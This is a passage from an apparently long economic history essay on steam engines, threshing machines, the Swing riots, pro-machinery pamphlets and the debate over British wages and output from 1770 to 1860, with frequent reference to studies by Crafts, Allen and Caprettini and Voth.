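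The miners needed the engines because they could not work in a flooded mine. Smiles writes that when one engine broke down and the water drove the miners out, they threatened to tear the firm's engineer, William Murdock, to pieces, then carried him home on their shoulders after he repaired it. Another time, several hundred miners marched on Truro, vowing to destroy every engine Boulton had put up in Cornwall, but they were angry about a wage cut, not the engines.

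### Horsepower and the market for mills

Cornwall needed a limited number of pumps, and Boulton wanted to sell engines that could turn machinery. In June 1781 he wrote that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam mill mad", according to *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to the firm's archive. He thought mills offered "a field that is boundless". Watt designed the rotary engine but doubted that it would pay. He asked Boulton not to seek orders from cotton mills, because so many were being built on fast rivers that he thought the trade would soon be overcrowded.

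A royalty on saved coal made no sense for a brewer who ground his malt with horses and had never owned a steam engine. Watt needed a measure this customer would understand, so he used the horse, and set one horsepower at 33,000 pounds lifted one foot in a minute. A brewer with ten horses at the mill could then ask for a ten-horsepower engine and expect it to do their work. Few horses can keep up Watt's rate all day, so the comparison was, if anything, generous to the buyer. The engine could also run day and night, replacing thirty horses working in eight-hour shifts.

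Horsepower also gave the firm a simple way to charge. It charged £5 a year per horsepower for rotary engines, or £6 in London, and nobody had to work out how much coal another engine would have burned. Customers were soon ordering engines by horsepower. In late 1786 the firm had orders for a 40-horsepower engine to grind plate glass, and for 20- and 10-horsepower engines for Scottish distilleries. But horsepower measured only how much work an engine could do, so a buyer still had to compare the cost of coal with the cost of feeding horses.

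### Albion Mills

In 1783 Boulton began planning a huge steam flour mill by Blackfriars Bridge in London to show manufacturers what the rotary engine could do. London investors were wary, and he and Watt provided most of the capital. When the company applied for a charter in 1784, millers and flour dealers objected that steam would ruin wind and water mills, take work from labourers and lower the price of bread. They blocked the charter, and the company went ahead as an ordinary partnership. Boulton complained that by the same reasoning people should also give up water mills and go back to grinding corn by hand.

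The mill opened in 1786. It eventually had two fifty-horsepower engines, which drove twenty pairs of millstones, hoisted grain out of barges and sifted the flour. Smiles says it usually ground 16,000 bushels of wheat a week, enough by Boulton's estimate to feed 150,000 people. So many sightseers came that they got in the workmen's way, and the managers planned a masquerade ball. Watt asked, "What have Dukes, Lords, and Ladies to do with masquerading in a flour-mill?" The mill made the engine famous but was expensive to build and badly managed, and it never made a profit.

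Albion Mills did hurt its competitors. London Museum's *London from the roof of the Albion Mills* records that its cheap flour drove the millers of Lambeth out of business, and Vauxhall History's *Albion Mill* reports that the company had a near-monopoly of the London flour trade. But a ballad of 1791, in the collection *Songs from the Age of Steam*, complains that the owners could have made flour cheaper and instead let the price of bread rise.

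On 2 March 1791 the mill burned down. The Insurance Museum's *Significant Fires in the Industrial Revolution* puts the fire at 6.30 in the morning and says it gutted the building within two hours. The tide was unusually low, so the insurance companies' firemen struggled to get water from the Thames. After a scuffle with spectators, they turned their hoses on the crowd. Rival millers and many other Londoners celebrated. Past Tense's *The Albion Mills* (2019) quotes a slogan of the time: "Success to the mills of ALBION but NO Albion Mills."

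The story that angry millers or mill workers set the fire is much less certain. Smiles, a Victorian biographer who admired both partners, states as fact that arsonists lit the mill in several places, fastened the main cock of the water cistern and waited for low tide. Boulton also suspected foul play and wanted the government to investigate, but no culprits were ever found. John Rennie, who had designed the milling machinery, and Wyatt, the mill's manager, blamed a large corn machine that lacked grease. Their explanation reflected badly on how the mill was run, so they had little reason to invent it. Flour mills caught fire easily, and the Thames has a low tide about twice a day. An accident therefore seems more likely, though the fastened cock would be hard to explain if that report is true.

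The ruin stood for years, and some people think it inspired the "dark Satanic Mills" in William Blake's poem, though this is a guess. The loss of about £10,000, most of it Boulton's and Watt's, is better documented.

People who lived near steam mills had to breathe the smoke, but they had no share in the saving on coal. A Watt engine used about 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, so the two engines at Albion Mills would have burned more than thirteen tons a day if they ran day and night at full power. In 1821 Parliament made it easier to prosecute the owners of smoky engine furnaces, but industrial towns stayed smoky for more than a century.

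### Did Watt's patent hold back steam?

An Act of 1775 extended Watt's patent to 1800. The patent covered every engine with a separate condenser, including those that improved on Watt's. In 1781 the Cornish engineer Jonathan Hornblower patented an engine that used the steam twice, in two cylinders. Boulton and Watt warned the public in newspaper advertisements not to use it, and in 1799 they beat Hornblower in court. Lord Kenyon, one of the judges, ruled for Watt but remarked that through patents "great oppression is practised on inferior mechanics". Bottomley (2016), in *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, finds that none of the other judges in the Boulton and Watt cases shared his doubts.

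The patent clearly cost Hornblower and the mine owners money, but it is harder to say whether it held back the whole country. Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that it did, perhaps by a decade or two. They calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt held his patents and more than 4,000 a year in the following decades. They point out that engines hardly improved in efficiency under the patent but became about five times as efficient between 1810 and 1835.

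Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts British steam power at 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830. It therefore grew by about 5% a year both before and after 1800. The yearly additions were larger after the patent expired mainly because there was more steam power to start with, so they are weak evidence that the expiry sped up adoption.

The argument from efficiency is stronger, but Nuvolari, who also thinks the patent did serious harm, found that Cornish engines did not improve when it ended. Mine owners no longer had to pay the royalty, and they neglected their engines for about a decade. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine, so that engineers could copy whatever worked best. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and let others copy it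 freely. Average duty rose from 28 million in the early 1820s to over 50 million by the 1840s. The patent would have prevented much of this copying, but its expiry alone did not start it.

Two other studies reject the claim that Watt's patent delayed the development of steam power. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, argue that high-pressure steam came late for other reasons, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses archival records to argue that Boulton and Watt went to court reluctantly and were eventually willing to license the condenser. Nuvolari and Boldrin and Levine, by contrast, hold that the firm refused licences to rival engineers. Both accounts could be right about different years, since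 a firm can refuse rivals for a long time and then settle with them. The patent probably slowed some improvements, but it can't explain why steam remained a minor source of power for a generation after 1800.

### Steam's late contribution to growth

Crafts used growth accounting to measure how much steam added to British output per worker. He added two effects. The first is the effect of giving each worker more steam power, weighted by the share of national income that went to engine owners. The second is the effect of steam power getting cheaper, measured by the resources this saved. From 1800 to 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but that share was only 0.4%, so the first effect added about 0.02 percentage points of growth a year (3.9 × 0.004 = 0.016). Crafts assumed that the second effect was zero in those years because the cost of steam power in Lancashire had stopped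 falling.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total added to yearly growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Most of the jump after 1830 came from steam railways. Factory engines took even longer to have much effect. Steam did not catch up with water as a source of power until 1830, when engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital. Steam power cost a Lancashire mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after better boilers had made high-pressure engines practical in textile mills. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity about eighty years after Watt's engine. Electric power in the United States took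 about forty years to have its main effect.

These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as inventions that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Many later power looms ran on steam, but the first spinning mills used horses and water. The indirect benefits may have been much larger after 1850. If so, steam's contribution came even later than the figures suggest.

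Boulton and Watt promised mine owners smaller coal bills, and usually delivered them once the engine was working properly. Boulton claimed in 1787 that without their engine Cornwall would no longer exist as a mining county, because the extra coal needed for common engines would have cost more than the mines' profits. He may have been nearly right about Cornwall. But on Crafts's estimates, the fall in the cost of steam power between 1760 and 1800 was worth only about 0.2% of Britain's national income, and the "boundless" market in mills made little difference to the country as a whole until the middle of the nineteenth century.

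## Threshing machines and the pamphlets written for workers, 1830–1835

Boulton and Watt had promoted the steam engine to people who could afford to buy one. In the autumn of 1830, after farm labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, the London publisher Charles Knight started promoting machinery to the people whose work it replaced. He promised them cheaper goods and more jobs. In 1835 he published a book for factory owners on how machines could rid them of expensive workers.

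### Winter work on the farm

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Labourers did it by beating the harvested crop with a flail, a stick hinged to a long handle. It gave them work in the months when farms had little else for them to do. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) cites an estimate that threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A Canterbury landowner described a parish with twenty-three barns and no machines, where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

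Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread slowly until prices fell after 1810. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain as by hand, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. At the Canterbury parish, three workers with a horse-driven machine could have replaced the fifteen men, and some of those three workers might have been women or boys.

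Labourers who lost this work had little else to live on. Hammond and Hammond (1911), in *The Village Labourer*, explain that cottagers once had the right to graze animals and cut fuel on common land. As landowners enclosed the commons, families came to depend almost entirely on wages. A man without wages in January had to ask for parish relief. A farmer who bought a machine therefore saved all of the threshers' wages, while the parish's other ratepayers helped support the threshers.

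Caprettini and Voth compared 1834 unemployment in parishes with and without threshing machines. They give winter rates of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures are probably increases from summer to winter, because the study's table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%. Summer unemployment was about the same in both groups, as one would expect if the machines replaced only winter work.

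### The Swing riots

Labourers destroyed the first threshing machine of the Swing Riots in the Elham Valley in east Kent on the night of 28 August 1830. By the third week of October they had destroyed more than 100 in the area, according to History of Information's *In the Swing Riots Agricultural Workers Destroy Threshing Machines*. By early December the unrest had spread across southern England and East Anglia. Farmers, magistrates and clergymen received threatening letters signed "Swing" or "Captain Swing", an imaginary leader like the Luddites' Ned Ludd. The name apparently referred to the swinging stick of the flail.

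The labourers wanted a better living, and their methods varied from place to place. *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing* (Griffin, 2009) notes that they broke few threshing machines in much of Surrey and east Sussex, where crowds demanded higher wages and more generous relief. Elsewhere people burned barns and hayricks at night, often those of farmers or poor-relief officials with a reputation for meanness. Many also wanted lower tithes, the payments that supported the Church of England. Farmers resented tithes too, so they and their labourers agreed on this.

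Estimates of the number of incidents depend on what historians include. Beckett's *Swing riots* gives more than 1,400. Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 in 45 counties between 1830 and 1832, using a larger collection of court records and newspaper reports. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

The first Kent machine-breakers to stand trial received light sentences. The Whig government that took office in November was much harsher, and sent special commissions of judges to five of the affected counties. In Hampshire, University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* reports, the commission tried 300 men and sentenced 101 to death, though all but three of these escaped hanging. For the country as a whole, Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing* gives these totals:

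| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Trials | nearly 2,000 |
| Death sentences | 252 |
| Executions | 19 |
| Imprisonment | 644 |
| Transportation to Australia | nearly 500 |

Griffin found that people in the south-east went on setting fires throughout 1831, although historians had long believed that these punishments ended the protests. Griffin also found that earlier historians had counted only about one fire in eleven. But open attacks on machines almost stopped, and Griffin found only one threshing machine destroyed in the region in 1832 and 1833.

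### How far the machines caused the riots

Labourers had many reasons to riot in 1830 besides threshing machines. The harvest was poor, poor relief was becoming less generous, and news of revolution had arrived from France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth tried to isolate the machines' effect on the unrest.

Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or rent with a machine included. In others, manufacturers promoted their machines by listing the names and locations of customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, then compared where the machines were with where riots occurred across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in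 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

This comparison could overstate the machines' effect, because parishes with machines might have had more riots for some other reason. It could also understate the effect, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble.

Farmers' fears or local politics might explain why some parishes had more machines than others, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type to isolate the machines' effect on riots. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils because heavy clay held water and was difficult to work. Soil therefore influenced where farmers bought machines, but gave labourers no separate reason to riot. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. This method,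 which economists call instrumental variables, uses only the differences in machine numbers that can be predicted from the soil.

By this method, each additional recorded machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, while a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. The larger figure is hard to believe, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots, but machines missing from the data probably explain much of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had appeared in the advertisements. If the data therefore include about one machine in nine, a rough correction reduces the effect of each real machine to about 0.7 riots, which is still large.

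The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Wheat districts could have been more restless for other reasons, such as larger farms with more hired labour. Caprettini and Voth answer that parishes with light and heavy soil were similar in their share of farm workers, their spending on relief and their level of unrest before 1830. The last check is fairly weak because they found little unrest before 1830 in either group. The study provides good evidence that threshing machines helped cause the riots, but its estimate of riots per machine is much less certain.

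Caprettini and Voth also report evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in the half of parishes farther from manufacturing towns, and that it was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. A labourer in a remote village with no common land had fewer choices than one near a growing town, who could leave to look for work.

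### Charles Knight's pamphlets

Knight had lost his money in the financial crash of 1825. He recovered by publishing for the Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge, a group of educators and politicians who wanted to provide cheap books for working people, including advice for machine-breakers. The society's leading figure, Henry Brougham, became Lord Chancellor in the government that set up the special commissions, whose judges sentenced machine-breakers.

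Knight's first reply to the riots was *An Address to the Labourers, on the Subject of Destroying Machinery*, an anonymous eight-page pamphlet published in about October 1830. It cost a penny, or less in bulk. It sold 10,000 copies in a few days and another 120,000 later, according to *Lord Brougham, Charles Knight, and The Rights of Industry* (Kennedy, 1962), as quoted in History of Information's *Charles Knight Promotes the Advantages of Technology to Agricultural Workers who Destroy*. Few copies survive, but the figures may still be right because people seldom keep penny pamphlets.

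In a much longer book that followed, *The results of machinery*, Knight promised "cheap production and increased employment" in the title. It had 216 pages, cost a shilling and was also anonymous. Knight dated it 28 December 1830, while the special commissions were still sitting. He also produced a version called *Cottage Evenings*, with examples more familiar to farm workers.

History of Information's *In Response to the Swing Riots Charles Knight Explains How Mechanized Printing* quotes Knight at length. He told his readers that people who objected to machines suffered from "a want of knowledge", and his main example was the book they were holding. Before printing, he wrote, men copied books by hand and few people could afford them. One printer could do the work of 200 copyists, so 199 probably lost their jobs. But cheap books sold so well that printers, paper-makers, type-founders and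 bookbinders soon employed at least a hundred times as many people. George now makes a similar argument about AI.

Knight then estimated what would happen if copyists had to produce his own book:

| | Copied by hand | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £2 | 1 shilling |
| Copies sold | 250 | 10,000 |
| Total spent by buyers | £500 | £500 |
| Copyists or printers employed for a week | 250 | about 20 |

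On these figures, printing eliminates 230 jobs. Knight expected the related trades to make up for this because they would supply forty times as many books, but he didn't say how many people they employed. If only six people made the paper, ink and bindings for the 250 handwritten copies, 10,000 printed copies would need 240, and total employment would be about the same. With more than six, printing would create jobs overall, so Knight's claim about books is quite plausible.

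He said less about the copyists, who "had to turn their hands to some other trade". He didn't say which trade or what it paid. He also wrote that machines had the same good effects in almost every trade "sooner or later", but later benefits would do little for a man who needed work that winter.

Knight had sold 50,000 copies of *The Results of Machinery* by 1845, but it is unclear how many went to the workers he addressed. A shilling was about a day's pay for a handloom weaver in 1830. The bulk discount on the *Address* suggests that he expected landowners, employers or clergymen to buy copies and hand them out. The sales figures cannot show whether labourers read either work or found it convincing. Attacks on machines declined soon after the pamphlets appeared, but the government was also transporting machine-breakers to Australia at the time.

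### What Andrew Ure told factory owners

In 1835 Knight published *The Philosophy of Manufactures* by Andrew Ure, a Scottish doctor and chemist who had spent months touring the mills of northern England. Ure wrote that every improvement in machinery aimed "to supersede human labour altogether, or to diminish its cost". He said owners could replace men with women and children, and trained craftsmen with ordinary labourers. He thought this would also solve a discipline problem, because "the more skilful the workman, the more self-willed and intractable" he became. He cited a mill owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week by installing self-acting mules (spinning machines that needed far less skill to run) and dismissing nearly forty men who earned about 25 shillings each.

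Ure used the same book to defend factories to the public. He called the aims of scientific improvement in manufacturing "philanthropic", because machines spared workers from exhausting and repetitive effort. He wrote that a power-loom weaver had almost nothing to do and enjoyed "good, unfailing wages, besides a healthy workshop gratis", while the hand weaver ruined his health in a damp hovel. He also reported that he had never seen anyone beat a child in a mill, and compared the children at work there to "lively elves".

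Some of what Ure wrote was consistent, since a machine can make work lighter for those who stay and still put others out of a job. But wages were not unfailing for the forty spinners at Stockport. Ure suggested elsewhere that displaced spinners could mind power looms for 15 shillings a week, which would have cut these men's pay by 40%.

Karl Marx used Ure's book against him in *Capital Volume One* (1867), writing that Ure expressed the spirit of the factory with "undisguised cynicism". Marx quoted Ure's remark that, with science on the side of capital, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Ure was describing the self-acting mule, which mill owners had commissioned to break the power of striking spinners. Yet Ure also complained that people accused science of helping rich capitalists to harass the poor.

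Marx found better evidence in the testimony of James Nasmyth, an engineer and machine-maker, than in Ure's contradictions. Nasmyth told an official inquiry that after long strikes in 1851 he had introduced machines that boys could supervise. He cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. His account supports what Ure had told employers.

Marx was sometimes unfair to Ure. He wrote that Ure thought it medieval to stop thirteen-year-olds from working twelve hours a day, but in the passage Marx seems to have had in mind, Ure was objecting to a ten-hour limit for adults.

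Ure was replying to the factory reformers. In 1832 a parliamentary committee under Michael Sadler had heard workers describe cruelty in the mills and London doctors warn that factory labour caused disease and deformity. Ure pointed out that few of these doctors had examined factory workers, and quoted a Manchester hospital doctor who thought the mills healthy. His objection to the doctors was reasonable, but he relied heavily on mill owners, who had welcomed him and shown him around.

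The reformers continued to demand a ten-hour day. Ure had warned that the trade would go to foreign competitors if hours were shortened. In 1847 Parliament passed a ten-hour limit for women and young people in textile mills, and the industry kept growing. Marx admired the factory system's "giant strides" under a shorter working day.

### Did machines bring more work?

Knight's prediction held up fairly well in cotton, even on the figures Marx collected to attack this kind of argument. Cotton factories in the United Kingdom employed 379,213 people in 1857 and 452,569 in 1861. Marx stressed the fall to 401,064 by 1868, after the American Civil War had interrupted cotton supplies and owners had improved their machines, but that was still more than in 1857. These figures leave out the handloom weavers, whose trade had collapsed by then, and they can't show whether displaced workers got any of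 the new jobs.

Threshing was different because cheaper threshing did not create more grain to thresh. A farmer with a horse-driven machine would have needed about five times the harvest to keep all his threshers busy. Families would not have eaten five times as much bread, even if the whole saving had reached the baker. Knight's *Address* was therefore written for workers for whom his argument was especially weak.

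New jobs did not replace the lost work either. Caprettini and Voth find that threshing machines replaced unskilled workers without creating skilled occupations on the farm, and raised landowners' profits while reducing labour's share of income. Craftsmen got work building the machines, but the machines lasted for years, so building them did not provide work every winter. Hammond and Hammond accept that English farms were producing more food in this period, but argue that feeding the factory towns "did not make life cheaper" for the village labourer.

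The labourers' children and grandchildren had better prospects. Many moved to towns for work in manufacturing, railways and other growing industries, and over several generations farming came to employ a much smaller share of the population. Knight's "sooner or later" fairly described what happened to these families, but many of the men who had threshed by hand in 1830 were too old, too poor or too far away to benefit.

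In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth argues that a society can adopt labour-saving machines without such unrest if its welfare system makes sure "people don't lose out too much". Parliament instead passed a new Poor Law in 1834 that made relief harder and more humiliating to obtain, which set off another wave of protest.

The riots may have done more than the pamphlets to protect winter work. In the abstract of an earlier version, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas with Swing riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, and that patenting slowed there too. The published abstract omits this finding, so it deserves less weight than the rest. If it is correct, the rioters preserved some jobs for a while but also slowed technical progress in their districts.

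## Did British pay keep up with output, 1770–1860?

Hand spinners, weavers and threshers lost heavily, but most British workers did none of these jobs. People who use the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI therefore often cite national figures for pay and output. The best known are from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

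Allen named the slow period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. On Allen's figures, Engels was largely right about who gained. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

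Allen also gives growth rates for shorter periods:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Before 1800, wages grew slightly faster than output. They fell behind mostly between 1800 and 1830, so even on Allen's figures the worst of the pause lasted about thirty years, not sixty.

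### Why a shortage of capital could hold wages down

Allen argues that Britain did not have enough capital to make full use of its new technology. Suppose a town has 100 workers and just enough workshops and machines for them. A new method doubles each worker's output but also doubles the space and machinery each worker needs. The workshops now have room for only 50 workers. Workers compete for those places, which keeps wages down, and the owners make high profits. If the owners spend part of their profits on new workshops, the town eventually has room for all 100 again. Employers then have to compete for workers, and wages catch up with the higher output.

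In this example, employers can't make up for missing workshops by hiring more people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital, such as workshops, and labour can replace each other. It equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function, which keeps labour's share of income constant. Allen estimates that it was only about 0.2 in Britain in 1810. Much of the investment went into houses and streets for growing towns, and each new worker needed roughly the same amount of these.

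Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so capitalists and landowners had to pay for all the investment. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landowners about 14%:

Investment as a share of national income = 0.196 × capital's share + 0.138 × land's share

Investment comes to 7.5% of national income with Allen's income shares for 1780 (23.3% for capital and 21.4% for land), and 9.7% with the shares for 1850 (42.1% and 10.5%). The shift of income towards capitalists therefore helped to pay for the factories and towns that later allowed wages to rise. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with output, because investment would then have been too low. That conclusion depends on nobody else being able to pay for the investment. Allen's model leaves out the possibility that a government could have taxed the profits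 and built the houses and streets itself.

Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it then reproduced the timing of the changes in between, including the stagnation of wages and the later recovery. This is a good test of the explanation, but it can't show that the wage and output figures are correct. Nobody recorded total profits at the time, so Allen subtracted wages and rents from national income and counted the rest as profit. Errors in the wage and output figures therefore also affect the profit figures.

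### Disputed figures for wages and output

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks workers did much better. In his index, real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would match Allen's figure for output. Clark's estimate of output growth is also lower than Allen's, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution.

Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than earlier ones in some respects and worse in others. He argues that an index combining the best parts of both stays close to the older, gloomier estimates. Clark's estimate of national income in 1801 relied on rents for newly let property. Prices were rising during the war with France, so new tenants paid more than existing ones. If Clark overestimated income in 1801 as a result, his figures would understate growth after that date. Allen also finds a pause, though a weaker one, when he puts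 Clark's wages into his own model.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data either, but still rejects much of Allen's account. Using Allen's method, Crafts found that output per worker grew 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. He also points out that the 12% rise in wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, while Allen's preferred price index gives 18%. With both corrections, output per worker grew about twice as fast as wages, not four times.

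Crafts then used newer estimates of British output, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. These include a price index for everything the country produced. Allen did not have this index in 2009 and instead adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought.

### Two ways of adjusting wages for prices

In this example, a mill worker's weekly output doubles from 20 yards of cloth to 40, but the price of cloth halves from 10 pence a yard to 5. Bread stays at 10 pence a loaf, and the worker's pay stays at 100 pence a week. Before the change, the worker spends all of it on nine loaves and one yard of cloth.

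| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth made in a week | 20 yards | 40 yards |
| Price of a yard of cloth | 10 pence | 5 pence |
| Value of the cloth | 200 pence | 200 pence |
| Weekly wage | 100 pence | 100 pence |
| Wage as a share of the value | 50% | 50% |
| Wage measured in cloth | 10 yards | 20 yards |
| Cost of nine loaves and one yard of cloth | 100 pence | 95 pence |

The wage measured in cloth, which economists call the product wage, has doubled, exactly in line with output. Measured by what the worker buys, it has risen by only about 5%, because the worker spends most of it on bread. The mill owner still gets 100 pence, so he has not kept the difference between that 5% and the doubling of output. The people who gain are those who buy a lot of cloth.

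In Britain's case, many of them lived abroad. British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper compared with imports. An index of export prices relative to import prices fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840. Crafts applies both measures to the same money wages, setting 1770 at 100:

| | Output per worker | Wages at consumer prices | Wages at output prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
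| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

The difference is largest for 1800–1830, the worst years of Allen's pause. Wages rose by less than 5% when adjusted for consumer prices, but by 19% when adjusted for output prices, which was about twice as fast as output per worker.

Adjusting pay for consumer prices shows how well workers could live on it, while adjusting it for output prices shows whether employers and landowners were taking a larger part of what workers produced. Using output prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 59.2% in 1840, while Allen finds that it fell to 49.0%. Even if labour's share fell, pay did not necessarily fall. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a falling labour share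 accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

Allen had also calculated labour's share in the money of the day, which avoids the need for a price index, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that calculation relied on older estimates of national income, so the dispute is partly about prices and partly about how much Britain produced. Crafts has the better output data, and his figure for 1840 is close to an independent estimate of 56.6% for 1846. The case for a large fall in labour's share is therefore weaker than it was in 2009.

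Owners of capital still gained a lot on Crafts's figures. Of every £100 Britain produced in 1770, £61 went to labour, £17 to capital and £22 to land. By 1840 the same number of workers produced £144, of which £85 went to labour, £41 to capital and £18 to land. Capital owners, who were far fewer than workers, gained about £24, as much as all the workers together. But part of the increase in capital's share came from landowners' share, and Crafts describes this shift as a redistribution between old and new rich.

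The Economist uses wages adjusted for output prices to argue that the average employer paid workers reasonably fairly. It blames war and tariffs on imported grain for making food expensive, and concludes that "the villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines." The wage argument is a reasonable answer to the charge that employers were taking more and more of what workers produced. But The Economist also suggests that output prices make the growth in workers' purchasing power look more impressive. This confuses two measures, because purchasing power depends on the prices of what workers bought, and cheaper cotton exports did little for a labourer who spent most of his pay on food.

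### Population growth as an explanation

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, offer a different explanation for stagnant wages. Britain's population was growing fast, while the amount of land stayed the same. As more people worked the same land, each additional worker added less to output, which held down wages. In its simplest form, their model is:

W = (1−α) × A × (Z/L)^α

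Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land and L is the number of workers. α measures how much wages fall when there are more workers per unit of land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the effects of the Black Death, the plague of 1348, which killed a large part of the population and made labour scarce. They compared wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s and got an α of 0.70. At that value, doubling the number of workers would cut wages by 38%, and productivity would have to rise by 62% to keep wages unchanged.

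On this account, higher productivity raised the demand for workers, but the number of workers rose too. Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers and date the stagnation to about 1730–1800. The stagnation began more than thirty years before the spinning jenny, so machines can't have started it. In other wage series, it continues a few decades into the nineteenth century, when machines may have contributed.

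Allen partly agrees. When he ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because Britain no longer had to equip and house so many extra workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, and wages rose anyway because, Allen argues, enough capital had accumulated by then. Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on coal, which replaced wood, animals and other energy sources that needed land. In a fuller version of their model, α falls from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860, so extra workers depressed wages less. Capital accumulation and the shift to coal happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

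The population explanation also has a weakness. Bouscasse and colleagues make what they admit is a strong assumption, that employers paid workers according to their marginal productivity. They therefore cannot use their model to test Acemoglu and Johnson's view that workers' weak bargaining position helped keep pay down.

The wage record also has to be judged against population growth, which Crafts reports sped up from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. In earlier centuries, that acceleration would have been expected to lower real wages by about 25%. Instead they rose by about 12%. Without the new technology, many workers might have become poorer, although hand spinners lost their work to it.

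### What wage figures leave out

Many estimates of wages cover only men. *English Workers' Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution* (Lindert and Williamson, 1983), an influential and optimistic study, includes a table of earnings for adult men in eighteen occupations. Suppose a labourer earns 120 pence a week and his wife earns 24 pence by spinning. If his pay rises by 10% to 132 pence and she loses her work, a series of men's wages shows a 10% gain, but the family's income falls from 144 pence to 132, or by 8%. Including women's wages would not necessarily correct this, because a woman without work has no wage to include.

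In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Feinstein tried to measure how whole families fared. He estimated men's and women's earnings from manual work, then adjusted them for unemployment, the number of dependants and the cost of living in towns. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Crafts's table, which starts from Feinstein's money wages, shows earnings adjusted for consumer prices rising by about 42% between 1780 and 1850. Feinstein's other adjustments probably explain much of the difference.

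People may also have worked more days a year. A man who works 300 days instead of 250 at the same daily rate earns 20% more but has fifty fewer days off. Output per worker also rises, even if he produces no more per day. Allen did not adjust for longer working years and acknowledges that harder work may explain some of the rise in productivity. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf find a large increase in days worked in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, while an earlier study by Clark and a colleague suggests only modest changes.

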